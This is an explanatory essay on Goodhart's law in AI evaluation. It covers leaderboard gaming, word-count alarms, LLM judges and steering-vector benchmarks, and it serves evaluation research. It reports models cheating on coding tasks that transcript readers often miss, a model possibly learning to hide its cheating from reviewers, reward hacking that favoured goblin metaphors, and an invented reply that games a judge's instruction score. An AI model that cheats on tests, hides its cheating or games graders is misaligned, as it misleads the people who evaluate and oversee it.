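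The researcher could do the same with the word count by telling her writers about the nine listed words but paying them by a second, secret list. A writer who pads a story with "bride" gains nothing unless "bride" is on the secret list too. But if she returns a score for every draft, a writer can gradually work out the secret list by adding one word at a time and seeing which ones raise the score. Similarly, a company that tests 27 variants learns something about a leaderboard's voters even if it never sees their questions.

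### Reading transcripts

Reading a model's transcripts can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the final score, but it takes much longer, and automated readers miss a lot. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in transcripts known to contain it. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench puzzles, but on SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

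Misses of this size can make a time horizon overstate ability, even when all detected cheating counts as failure. In the example with 16-hour tasks, suppose there are 100 runs in the same proportions and the reader catches 24 of the 40 cheating runs (60%). The other 16 count as successes, so the success rate is 56% instead of 40%, and the horizon is 22 hours instead of 9.

The amount of detected cheating is itself a proxy for how much a model cheats. If a developer trains a model until reviewers find nothing, the model may have become honest or may have learned to hide its cheating. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Such training would put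 pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

### Several scoring rules and full disclosure

METR's three figures together are more useful than any one alone, because readers can see that the result depends on how cheating is treated. The researcher could likewise report her count with and without texts that consist mostly of listed words. However, reporting several figures leaves no single number to compare, and a company can advertise whichever one it prefers. It helps to name the main rule for handling such cases before looking at the results.

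Singh and colleagues want leaderboard operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many private variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Readers would then know how many attempts a provider had made and could correct for luck. But Singh and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to test unreleased models anonymously, and a company could move its trials to a private copy of the leaderboard with its own paid voters. Even with disclosure, a provider could still openly tune its models to voters' taste.

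### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping a test's contents secret makes it harder to game but also harder to check. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's measure relied in 2025 on only 14 tasks of one to four hours, and that their topics were public. It says a company could therefore improve its result by training on those topics, even by accident. A commenter replies that the case for rapid progress also rests on a six-year trend and on other datasets. Keeping the topics secret would have made such training harder, but outsiders couldn't then have pointed out how few tasks there were or what they covered. Public tasks also let outsiders find faulty tests, as OpenAI's auditors did with a benchmark they hadn't written.

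One compromise is to show confidential material to an outside evaluator. For METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

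The case for secrecy is much stronger for test questions than for results, because hiding the questions prevents targeted training, while hiding the results mainly protects whoever selected them. An evaluator can therefore keep the questions private while they are in use, publish the scoring rules and the number of attempts from the start, and release the questions when she retires them. For the word-count metric, she would publish each hidden word list after scoring and write a new one for the next round. Critics could then check the old list for missing words, but scores from different rounds would no longer be directly comparable.

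## Word counts as warning signs in released models

The researcher in the wedding example knew which behaviour she was looking for before she wrote her list. Developers of released models also have to notice behaviour that nobody planned, and a word count can help. If a chatbot's replies contain three times as many wedding words as they did last month, something has probably changed, even if the developers don't know what.

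When a word count is used as a warning sign, a rise is a reason to read some of the texts and look for a cause. The count becomes a target when somebody tries to raise or lower the number itself.

A word list that is too crude for scoring can still work as an alarm, because errors that stay the same from month to month cancel out when months are compared, and a false alarm leads only to some extra reading. As long as nobody selects or trains on the count, optimisation pressure doesn't weaken its link with the behaviour.

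A count can also pick up changes that readers would miss. Suppose a word appears in one of every 10,000 replies and its use rises by 175%. In a million replies, a script finds about 275 with the word instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 30. Someone who reads 200 replies a month will probably not see the word in the month before or after the rise.

Watching many words at once brings back the problem of lucky scores. With 26,657 words and an alarm set at three standard deviations for each word, about 36 words would trigger alarms each month by chance. Counting those words again in the next month's replies would rule out most of these false alarms.

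### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the report released with the model, describes conversations between two copies of it with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty space in place of ordinary text. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations keep drifting towards.

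Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, on average 95.7 times. "Dance" appeared in 99%, on average 60.0 times, and "eternal" in 99.5%, on average 53.8 times.

The emoji counts are less even. A spiral emoji averaged 15.0 uses per conversation but appeared in only 16.5% of conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725. The 200 conversations had about 3,000 uses in total, so that one supplied about 91% of them. Without it, the average would be about 1.4.

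The system card gives no baseline, such as the same counts for conversations between people or between other models. "Every" and "always" rank second and third on the list, but both are common in any long English text. Even without a baseline, 95 uses of "consciousness" are clearly unusual, but one would help in judging the counts for "love" or "feel".

The counts show that the vocabulary recurred, but it took reading the transcripts to establish that the conversations moved from philosophy to a spiritual tone. The set-up also contributed to the totals. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual content appeared. But the pattern also occurred outside free conversation. In automated tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

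The word counts also don't explain why the pattern appears. Anthropic says it emerged without intentional training. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it with image models repeatedly redrawing their own pictures until the pictures become caricatures. A slight leaning in the model could grow in a similar way as two copies reply to each other, but the counts can't test this. They can't show whether the model experiences anything either, and Anthropic says any connection between the pattern and experience is unclear.

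Anthropic cites posts by outside users about the same pattern in other Claude models, so the word count probably wasn't the first warning sign. The count added evidence of how regularly the pattern occurred.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a warning sign that had a baseline and a traceable cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

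The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per reply, "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often with Nerdy as in all other replies. If the increase had come from a general internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

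OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The word count had thus revealed a fault in the reward, which was itself a proxy for a playful, nerdy style. A goblin metaphor was an easy way to score well on it.

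The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins became training examples for later rounds. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

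In released models, mentions rose by 3,881.4% for the Nerdy style, 737.3% for Quirky and 452.9% for Cynical, but hardly changed or fell slightly for Professional and Efficient, according to OpenAI figures reported by Northeastern University (2026). The habit seems to have spread mainly to other informal styles.

The count showed only that the words had become more common. To find the cause, OpenAI had to break the count down by personality and examine the rewards and training data, which outsiders can't access. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the suspect reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but circumstantial. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. They became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

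### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

In both of these cases, people had noticed something odd before anyone counted. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) instead searched the whole vocabulary of 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each of 26,657 words, they compared the share of 2024 abstracts containing the word, p, with the share expected if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued, q. They left out 2023 because language models could already have affected it.

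The study measured a word's excess in two ways, as the ratio p/q and as the gap p − q, where p is the word's observed frequency and q is its expected frequency. "Delves" was 28.0 times as common as expected, and "underscores" was 13.8 times as common. "Potential" had the largest gap among its examples, at 5.2 percentage points.

A word can have a large excess for reasons other than language models. "Zika" reached a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, higher than that of "delves", because of an epidemic. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably" and "delves". A new disease wouldn't explain a rise in style words. During the COVID pandemic, the excess words were almost all content words. In 2024 there were 454 excess words, more than twice the pandemic's peak of 190, and 379 of them were style words.

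To estimate how many abstracts had been processed by a language model, the team counted those containing at least one word from a chosen set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The team used the average, 13.5%, as its lower bound for the share of processed abstracts in 2024.

It is a lower bound because models don't put a marker word in every abstract. Let β be the share of abstracts written or edited with a model, h the frequency of the marker in human writing and m its frequency in the model's. The observed frequency is (1 − β)h + βm, so

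gap = β(m − h),

which can't exceed β. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derive a tighter bound. Since m is at most 1, β is at least the gap divided by 1 − h. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%, so the gap is 17 points and the tighter bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues, using larger sets of words, estimate that 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025 had passed through a language model. For full papers, the December figure is 89%. They attribute the difference from earlier estimates to the weakness of simple gaps as a measure. Their use of only open-access papers may explain part of the difference, since Kobak and colleagues had found gaps of 20 to 21 points at the open-access publishers Frontiers and MDPI.

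All these figures depend on the assumption that human writing would have continued along its old trend. If people pick up "crucial" from reading machine-written papers, the method counts their own sentences as machine-assisted. Both teams think this effect is small, but they can't measure it separately. The estimates also don't show which abstracts were machine-assisted, or distinguish a draft that a model corrected from one it wrote entirely. Differences between countries are hard to interpret because, as Kobak and colleagues point out, native English speakers may use models just as often but delete the unnatural words.

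### What happened to "delve"

In spring 2024, certain words became known as signs of ChatGPT. Two studies of AI-written text listed "intricate", "pivotal", "showcasing" and others, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites public posts about "delve" from 30 March and 1 April. Authors who didn't want to look as if they had used a model now had a reason to avoid these words.

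In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta tracked the words month by month in the abstracts of about 1.3 million research papers posted on arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, while "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta had pointed out "significant" themselves, but in a paper with 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two better-known studies. Publicity may not fully explain the difference, because "significant" is also too ordinary a word to make a reader suspicious.

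The rival explanation is that newer models use the words less. Another team had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began before that, and that a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts. This is a good argument about how the decline started, but it doesn't explain why it continued. In *Beyond Via* (2026), Geng, Dong and Poibeau had eleven models rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that newer ones had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

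Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, counted 80 such terms in 1.25 million full articles from MDPI. The table gives the share of articles containing some of them:

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
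| pivotal | 5.2% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. Thelwall and Kousha suggest that authors avoided well-known markers or switched to models with other preferences, or that developers adjusted existing models. Publicity alone does not explain the pattern well. "Pivotal" was on one of the first lists, but its use only levelled off, and "underscores" kept becoming more common after Kobak and colleagues named it.

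Evidence from Korean also favours changes in the models as the explanation. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that the words now becoming less common are those that a 2024 model produces most, while the words still becoming more common are typical of 2026 models. The declining words include the Korean for "contribute" and "emphasize", which few authors would be embarrassed to use. According to the study, this pattern is consistent with a change of models but doesn't prove it.

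Most likely, authors started the decline of "delve" and newer models prolonged it. In the MDPI articles, "delve" fell by more than half in the same year that "enhance" rose by 13 points, so someone who tracked only "delve" would have wrongly concluded that machine-assisted writing was declining. New markers also keep appearing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that two recent OpenAI models used the phrase "rather than" in every research paper they wrote.

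### After the alarm

Geng and Trotta also tested how easily someone can suppress these warning words. They had GPT-4o mini revise abstracts, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The instruction made those words rarer but didn't eliminate them. The model had revised every abstract in both versions, so the lower count was not evidence of less machine editing.

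A developer who finds an unwanted habit has the same easy option of banning the words. OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, that The Decoder quotes as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless they are relevant. This is a reasonable stopgap for a model that has already been trained, but it leaves the tendency in place, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction.

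OpenAI also targeted the cause by removing the reward that favoured goblins and filtering creature words out of the training data. The filter is only a partial repair, because users had first complained about overfamiliarity, and a model trained without goblins could still be overfamiliar in other words. OpenAI's account includes no later measurement of overfamiliarity. Once a company has filtered or banned a word, a low count of that word is no longer evidence that the underlying behaviour has gone.

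It is therefore better to find the cause before trying to suppress the words. The developer can save a sample of the flagged replies, see which users, settings or model versions they come from, and check what changed in training when the count began to rise. After the repair, she should test the model without any instruction that bans the words, and look for other signs of the problem that the repair didn't directly affect. For overfamiliarity, these might be pet names or unrequested jokes.

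Less conspicuous words also stay useful as warning signs for longer. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) chose markers whose use had apparently not changed after the publicity. It notes that an author can easily delete a suspicious word but has more trouble adding the words a model leaves out. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" had become rarer in abstracts, and few authors would think of putting them back. But such small shifts can be detected only across many texts, and models' word preferences change with each generation. The Korean study therefore recommends publishing full frequency tables, so that others can search for new markers instead of relying on a list from 2024.

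## Language-model judges, human ratings and combined scores

A reader can tell a wedding story from a string of wedding words, which a word list can't do. In 2023, soon after the first wedding experiments on GPT-2, an independent researcher used GPT-3 to read and grade the outputs. Turner's team had tried a similar grader and dropped it in favour of the word count.

### Choosing steering vectors by GPT-3's "Yes"

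The researcher asked GPT-3 whether each completion mentioned or talked about weddings. GPT-3 could answer with only one token, and the score was the probability it gave to "Yes". Tokens other than "Yes" and "No" together usually received less than 1% of the probability, so ignoring them made little difference.

ChatGPT suggested pairs of phrases for new steering vectors, and the researcher compared these vectors with the original one at the same strength. The scores varied between vectors and between prompts. The third-placed vector did very well on the first prompt and badly on the last. He then added the top three vectors together, each at a third of the usual strength, and the sum scored higher than any of them alone. This is unlikely to be luck, because picking the three for their high scores should have biased the comparison in their favour. But he doesn't report testing the sum on new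 prompts.

Turner objected that the combined vector's completions were "monomaniacal" and suggested a lower strength. In one example, the model continued a prompt about science being the antidote to superstition with "I'm not a wedding expert". The author replied that he had deliberately aimed for single-mindedness to find out whether this kind of grading worked at all. He said the next step would be to work out what a person would want to see in a completion.

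GPT-3 answered correctly, since the text about science does talk about weddings. It should also answer "Yes" to a text that politely refuses to discuss weddings. The specification was at fault because it covered only whether weddings came up, not whether they fitted the prompt. A better grader can bring the score closer to the specification, but it can't correct a specification that differs from what the researcher wants.

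The probability of "Yes" also measures GPT-3's certainty rather than how much of the text is about weddings. A text that clearly mentions a wedding once and a text entirely about weddings could both score 0.99. A researcher who wants to measure the amount has to ask for a rating of it, for example on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Agreement among judges

Many steering studies now use newer models as judges. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tested whether two such judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agree. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, including weddings, anger and London, and had them write 30 tokens after the prompt "I think". The nine concepts, two ways of making the vector, two ways of applying it, two models and 16 strengths give 1,152 conditions. The study reports twice that number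 of experiments, 2,304, presumably because each judge scored every condition.

The agreement figures come from 72 conditions, which cover everything except strength:

| Measure of agreement | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.86) |
| Krippendorff's alpha, raw scores | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, after rescaling each judge | 0.85 |

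Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It was low on the raw scores because Gemini's scores averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.22. This gap does not affect the other three figures. Jafari and colleagues describe their intraclass correlation as a measure of absolute agreement, but applying the formula for consistency in ranking to their F-statistic of 8.02 gives (8.02 − 1)/(8.02 + 1) = 0.78. For two judges, the rescaled alpha nearly equals the correlation, so it adds little evidence.

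The two judges therefore rank conditions similarly but give them different absolute scores. If scores above 0.3 counted as successful steering, the average condition would pass with one judge and fail with the other.

The judges' scores also depend on their instructions. For anger, the criterion was that the text "contains angry words or angry sentiment". If the wedding criterion was worded the same way, a string of wedding words would score well with the judge, as it does with a word-count script.

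*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, September 2026) compared three judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 when all steering methods were pooled. Within single methods it ranged from 0.33 to 0.83, averaging 0.65 across the seven methods. The pooled figure is higher than this average because it includes easy distinctions between methods that work and methods that hardly do anything. Agreement was lowest for a method that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which Jafari and colleagues suggest may convey concepts more subtly. A researcher who wants weddings to come up naturally is looking for subtle texts, so she should expect less agreement than the pooled figure implies.

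### Agreement with people

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. The February study had no human raters and treated the judges' scores as correct, so its conclusion that such models can stand in for human evaluators goes beyond its evidence.

In the September paper's human check, one postgraduate student and GPT-4o-mini rated the same 50 texts, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.70. With 50 texts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.53 to 0.82. Because there was only one human rater, nobody can tell whether the disagreements came from GPT-4o-mini or from the student.

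*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) had three annotators decide whether each of 200 steered outputs showed a reasoning strategy, such as backtracking, more clearly than the unsteered version did. The language-model judges agreed with them 82% of the time. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how often the annotators said yes. If they said yes to 80% of the outputs, a judge that always said yes would have agreed with them 80% of the time.

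A judge can also agree more with people than with another judge, so the two kinds of agreement need separate tests. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a Qwen model that judged whether generated text was valid matched human labels in 80.9% of cases but matched GPT-5.4 in only 73.4%.

Studies often compare the judge with the average of several people, which flatters the judge because averaging removes some of the individual raters' noise. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this as the likely reason why its judge agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. The effect can be large. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three annotators scored 240 items, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78. The judge correlated with their average at 0.71, which the study calls comparable to the lower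 end of human agreement. But if r is the typical correlation between two people, here 0.76, a fourth person should correlate with the average of the three at

r / √(r + (1 − r)/3) ≈ 0.83.

On this fairer comparison, the judge did clearly worse than another person would have.

### Auto Steer against a plain request

A judge is more informative when it scores different qualities separately. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) evaluated Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool finds and changes the model's internal features that correspond to the request. They compared this with putting the request in the prompt.

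The study combined 14 requests with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, under four conditions, which gave 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 on how well it showed the requested behaviour and on how coherent it was. Accuracy was scored against the answer key.

| Model and measure | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
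| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer scored better than prompting on behaviour for both models, but the other two measures show its drawbacks. When the tool steered the smaller model to be educational, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

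The accuracy figures, which don't depend on a judge, support the judge's coherence ratings. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because a response without the required answer tag counted as wrong, and incoherent responses often lacked the tag.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. On the larger model, however, prompting hardly changed the behaviour score, so it kept the text intact partly because it had little effect. They tested the tool only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have done less damage. They also acknowledge that nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ratings.

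### Scoring without a judge

Pres and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate steering that doesn't need a judge. They wanted evaluations to resemble open-ended use, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a set of prompts, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite.
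2. Calculate how likely each continuation is under the unsteered model and under the steered model, and put the two sets of likelihoods on a comparable scale.
3. Pick the cases where the unsteered model leans least towards the behaviour, meaning the least likely positive continuations and the most likely negative ones.
4. Measure how far steering raises the positive ones and lowers the negative ones.

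One study tested steering methods on Llama 2 with 50 prompts per behaviour. In the hardest quarter of cases, a method for making the model truthful raised the log-likelihood of truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by 0.08. A vector meant to make the model short-sighted lowered the log-likelihood of both short-sighted and far-sighted answers, by 0.02 and 0.05. A single score for the difference between the two would have hidden that short-sighted answers had also become less likely.

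Probabilities can also show an effect that a sampled text doesn't show. When asked whether it would take a new car now or a better one in a year, the model steered to be short-sighted wrote that it would prefer "the latter". But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that point, so the model could easily have written "immediate" in another run.

For weddings, the positive continuation could mention a wedding in a way that fits the prompt, and the negative one could leave weddings out. But the method scores texts that GPT-4 wrote, not what the steered model writes, so a vector might raise the likelihood of a good wedding text and still make the model repeat "wedding" when it writes freely. Picking extreme cases can also cause regression to the mean, so even a random vector could appear to help if it reshuffled the likelihoods without spreading them further apart.

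### Why AxBench uses a harmonic mean

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, does score what the steered model writes. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini give each response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent. They had first tried a single overall rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. They added fluency because a model could otherwise score well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to people.

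If C, I and F are the three scores, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. Suppose the instruction is "How do I remove a coffee stain?" and the concept is weddings. The table compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, for four invented responses.

| Response | C | I | F | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
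|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent wedding story, no coffee stain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good advice, no wedding | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Clumsy advice with an awkward wedding reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good advice with a brief wedding reference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the wedding story above the clumsy advice because full marks for concept and fluency make up for ignoring the question. Under the harmonic mean, high marks can't compensate in this way. The wedding story also ties with the ordinary advice on the arithmetic mean, which therefore doesn't separate a model that keeps writing about weddings from one that never mentions them.

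AxBench's results depend on how it combines its scores. As the steering strength rose, the instruction score fell for every method, while the concept score rose at first and in some layers fell later. Under the harmonic mean, prompting averaged 0.89 and the best steering vectors averaged 0.54.

### How to game a combined score

The harmonic mean protects against the wedding story only if the evaluator applies it to each text before averaging. Suppose half of a model's responses are wedding stories with scores of 2, 0 and 2, and half are ordinary answers with 0, 2 and 2. Every response has a harmonic mean of zero, but the average scores are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. The AxBench totals in *MetaSteer* match this second calculation. For prompting on the smaller Gemma model, Jafari and colleagues report average scores of 0.74, 1.77 and 1.06, and a total of 1.05. Prompting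 scored about 0.7 on that model in the original benchmark, and the order of averaging may explain part of the difference.

A harmonic mean also puts the most optimisation pressure on the lowest score. A small increase in one score x raises H by H²/(3x²) times that increase. If the concept and fluency scores are 2 and the instruction score is 0.5, H is 1, and a small gain in the instruction score raises H 16 times as much as the same gain in the concept score. Training on H would therefore favour raising the instruction score, by whatever method is easiest.

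AxBench's instruction score is easy to raise because the judge is told to consider only whether the topic is related, regardless of how informative the text is. A model could reply, "Coffee stains are every bride's nightmare, and my cousin's groom spilled a whole cup at their wedding." This might get full marks on all three questions without giving any advice on removing the stain. It would be causal Goodhart, because the model raises the instruction score without following the instruction.

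Choosing settings by the combined score applies some of this pressure even without training. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one with the best score on five instructions and reported its score on five others. Using a second set of instructions corrects for scores that were high by chance, but the same judge graded both sets, so a strength that benefits from the judge's biases keeps its advantage. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the training examples and the prompts for the prompting method. It may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own, and the size of this effect can't be determined from the scores.

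A combined score can favour leaving the model unsteered. In the Auto Steer results, the harmonic mean of average behaviour and average coherence on the smaller model is 3.46 without steering and 2.68 with Auto Steer. On the larger model, it is 3.80 without steering, almost the same as the 3.82 with prompting. Academic questions already bring out a professional and analytical tone, so the unsteered model scores fairly well on behaviour and loses no coherence. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the separate scores and the change from the unsteered model beside any combined score.

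### Blinded human ratings

Turner's team also collected blinded ratings, which keep people from favouring the steered model. For such ratings, the evaluator shuffles steered and unsteered texts, removes all labels and has several people rate each text independently.

Model judges need blinding too. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges rated how well two database entries matched, and some prompts revealed the correct label. With those prompts, the judges' scores for matching pairs correlated with people's at only 0.23 to 0.41, which the study attributes to the labels. The correlations may also be low because people's scores for these pairs, which averaged 9.8, varied too little.

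Blinding is hard to maintain when a steered model brings every subject back to weddings, because raters will soon guess which texts are steered. Mixing in wedding texts that people wrote helps, as does not telling the raters what the experiment is about. The order of the texts may also matter, because a single mention of a bride may seem normal to a rater who has just read twenty completions full of weddings.

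Raters have their own tastes, including the preference for long answers that affects leaderboards. They may also have a stake in the result. Four of the five annotators in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* were authors of the study, although the fifth agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

How closely people agree depends on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, with pairwise correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The three annotators of video summaries reached only 0.72 to 0.78. High agreement shows that raters understood the task in the same way, but they could still share a bias.

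The main obstacle to using human raters is cost. For one method at one layer, AxBench requires three scores for each of 70,000 texts (500 concepts × 10 instructions × 14 strengths). If a rating takes 20 seconds, one person would need about 1,170 hours, which would cost about $9,300 at the video study's rate of $8 an hour. GPT-4o-mini would cost about $30 at the prices Wu and colleagues quote, assuming 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens per rating. It therefore makes sense to use a language-model judge for the search and human raters for a small sample of the results.

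### An evaluation plan for the wedding vector

Suppose the researcher wants to evaluate one wedding vector at five strengths. Her plan has seven steps, and most of them address a particular variant of Goodhart's law.

| Step | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the measures in advance | Regressional: she can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards | The specification may still be wrong |
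| Test the unsteered model | Validity: what the model writes anyway | Whether any strong push would have a similar effect |
| Test random vectors | Extremal: damage that comes from the size of the push | Whether the wedding references fit |
| Use unrelated prompts | Causal: wedding words forced into other subjects | Kinds of prompt she didn't think of |
| Keep a second measure out of tuning | Causal and adversarial: gains that exist only on the first measure | Errors that both measures share |
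| Have people read the highest scorers | Extremal: high scores that no longer mean good texts | Rare faults and the raters' own biases |
| Set a stopping rule | Extremal and regressional: too much strength and too many attempts | Damage that raters don't notice |

She first writes the specification: "The text responds to the prompt, reads well, and mentions weddings in a way that fits." She chooses a judge to give each text three scores from 0 to 2, which she combines with a harmonic mean. Before using the judge to evaluate the vector, she tries it on a few invented texts, including a polite refusal to discuss weddings, some gibberish and the coffee-stain reply. If the coffee-stain reply gets full marks, she changes the question about the prompt to ask whether the text answers it.

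Next, she collects 100 prompts for tuning and another 100 for the final test. None of them are about weddings, and they cover subjects such as tax, football and science. The final test also uses new completions, in case the chosen strength did well in tuning only by chance.

She then raises the steering strength step by step. At each strength, and once without steering, three blinded raters score 50 completions from 0 to 2 for how well they fit the prompt. She stops when the average falls more than 0.3 below the unsteered model's. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so a drop of 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Each rater scores at most 300 texts. At a minute per text, the three raters work 15 hours in total, which costs $120 at $8 an hour. She uses whichever strength below the stopping point has the best judge score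 on the tuning prompts.

For the final test, she generates ten completions for each of the 100 new prompts. She also tests the unsteered model and 19 random vectors, each as long as the wedding vector and applied at the same place and strength. If the wedding vector were no different from a random one, it would have a one in twenty chance of getting the highest concept score. It should get the highest score easily, so the fluency scores are more informative. If random vectors reduce fluency just as much, the damage comes from pushing the activations so hard, and a lower strength may help. If only the wedding vector reduces fluency, its direction is probably the cause.

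Her second measure is a version of the likelihood test by Pres and colleagues. For each of 50 prompts, a person writes one continuation in which a wedding fits and one that forces it in. A good vector should raise the likelihood of the fitting continuation more than that of the forced one. She looks at this result only after choosing the strength. If somebody else supplied the vector, she also keeps the test prompts and continuations secret until then. She reports any disagreement between the two measures. Once she adjusts the vector to improve the second measure, that measure is part of the tuning and she needs a new one.

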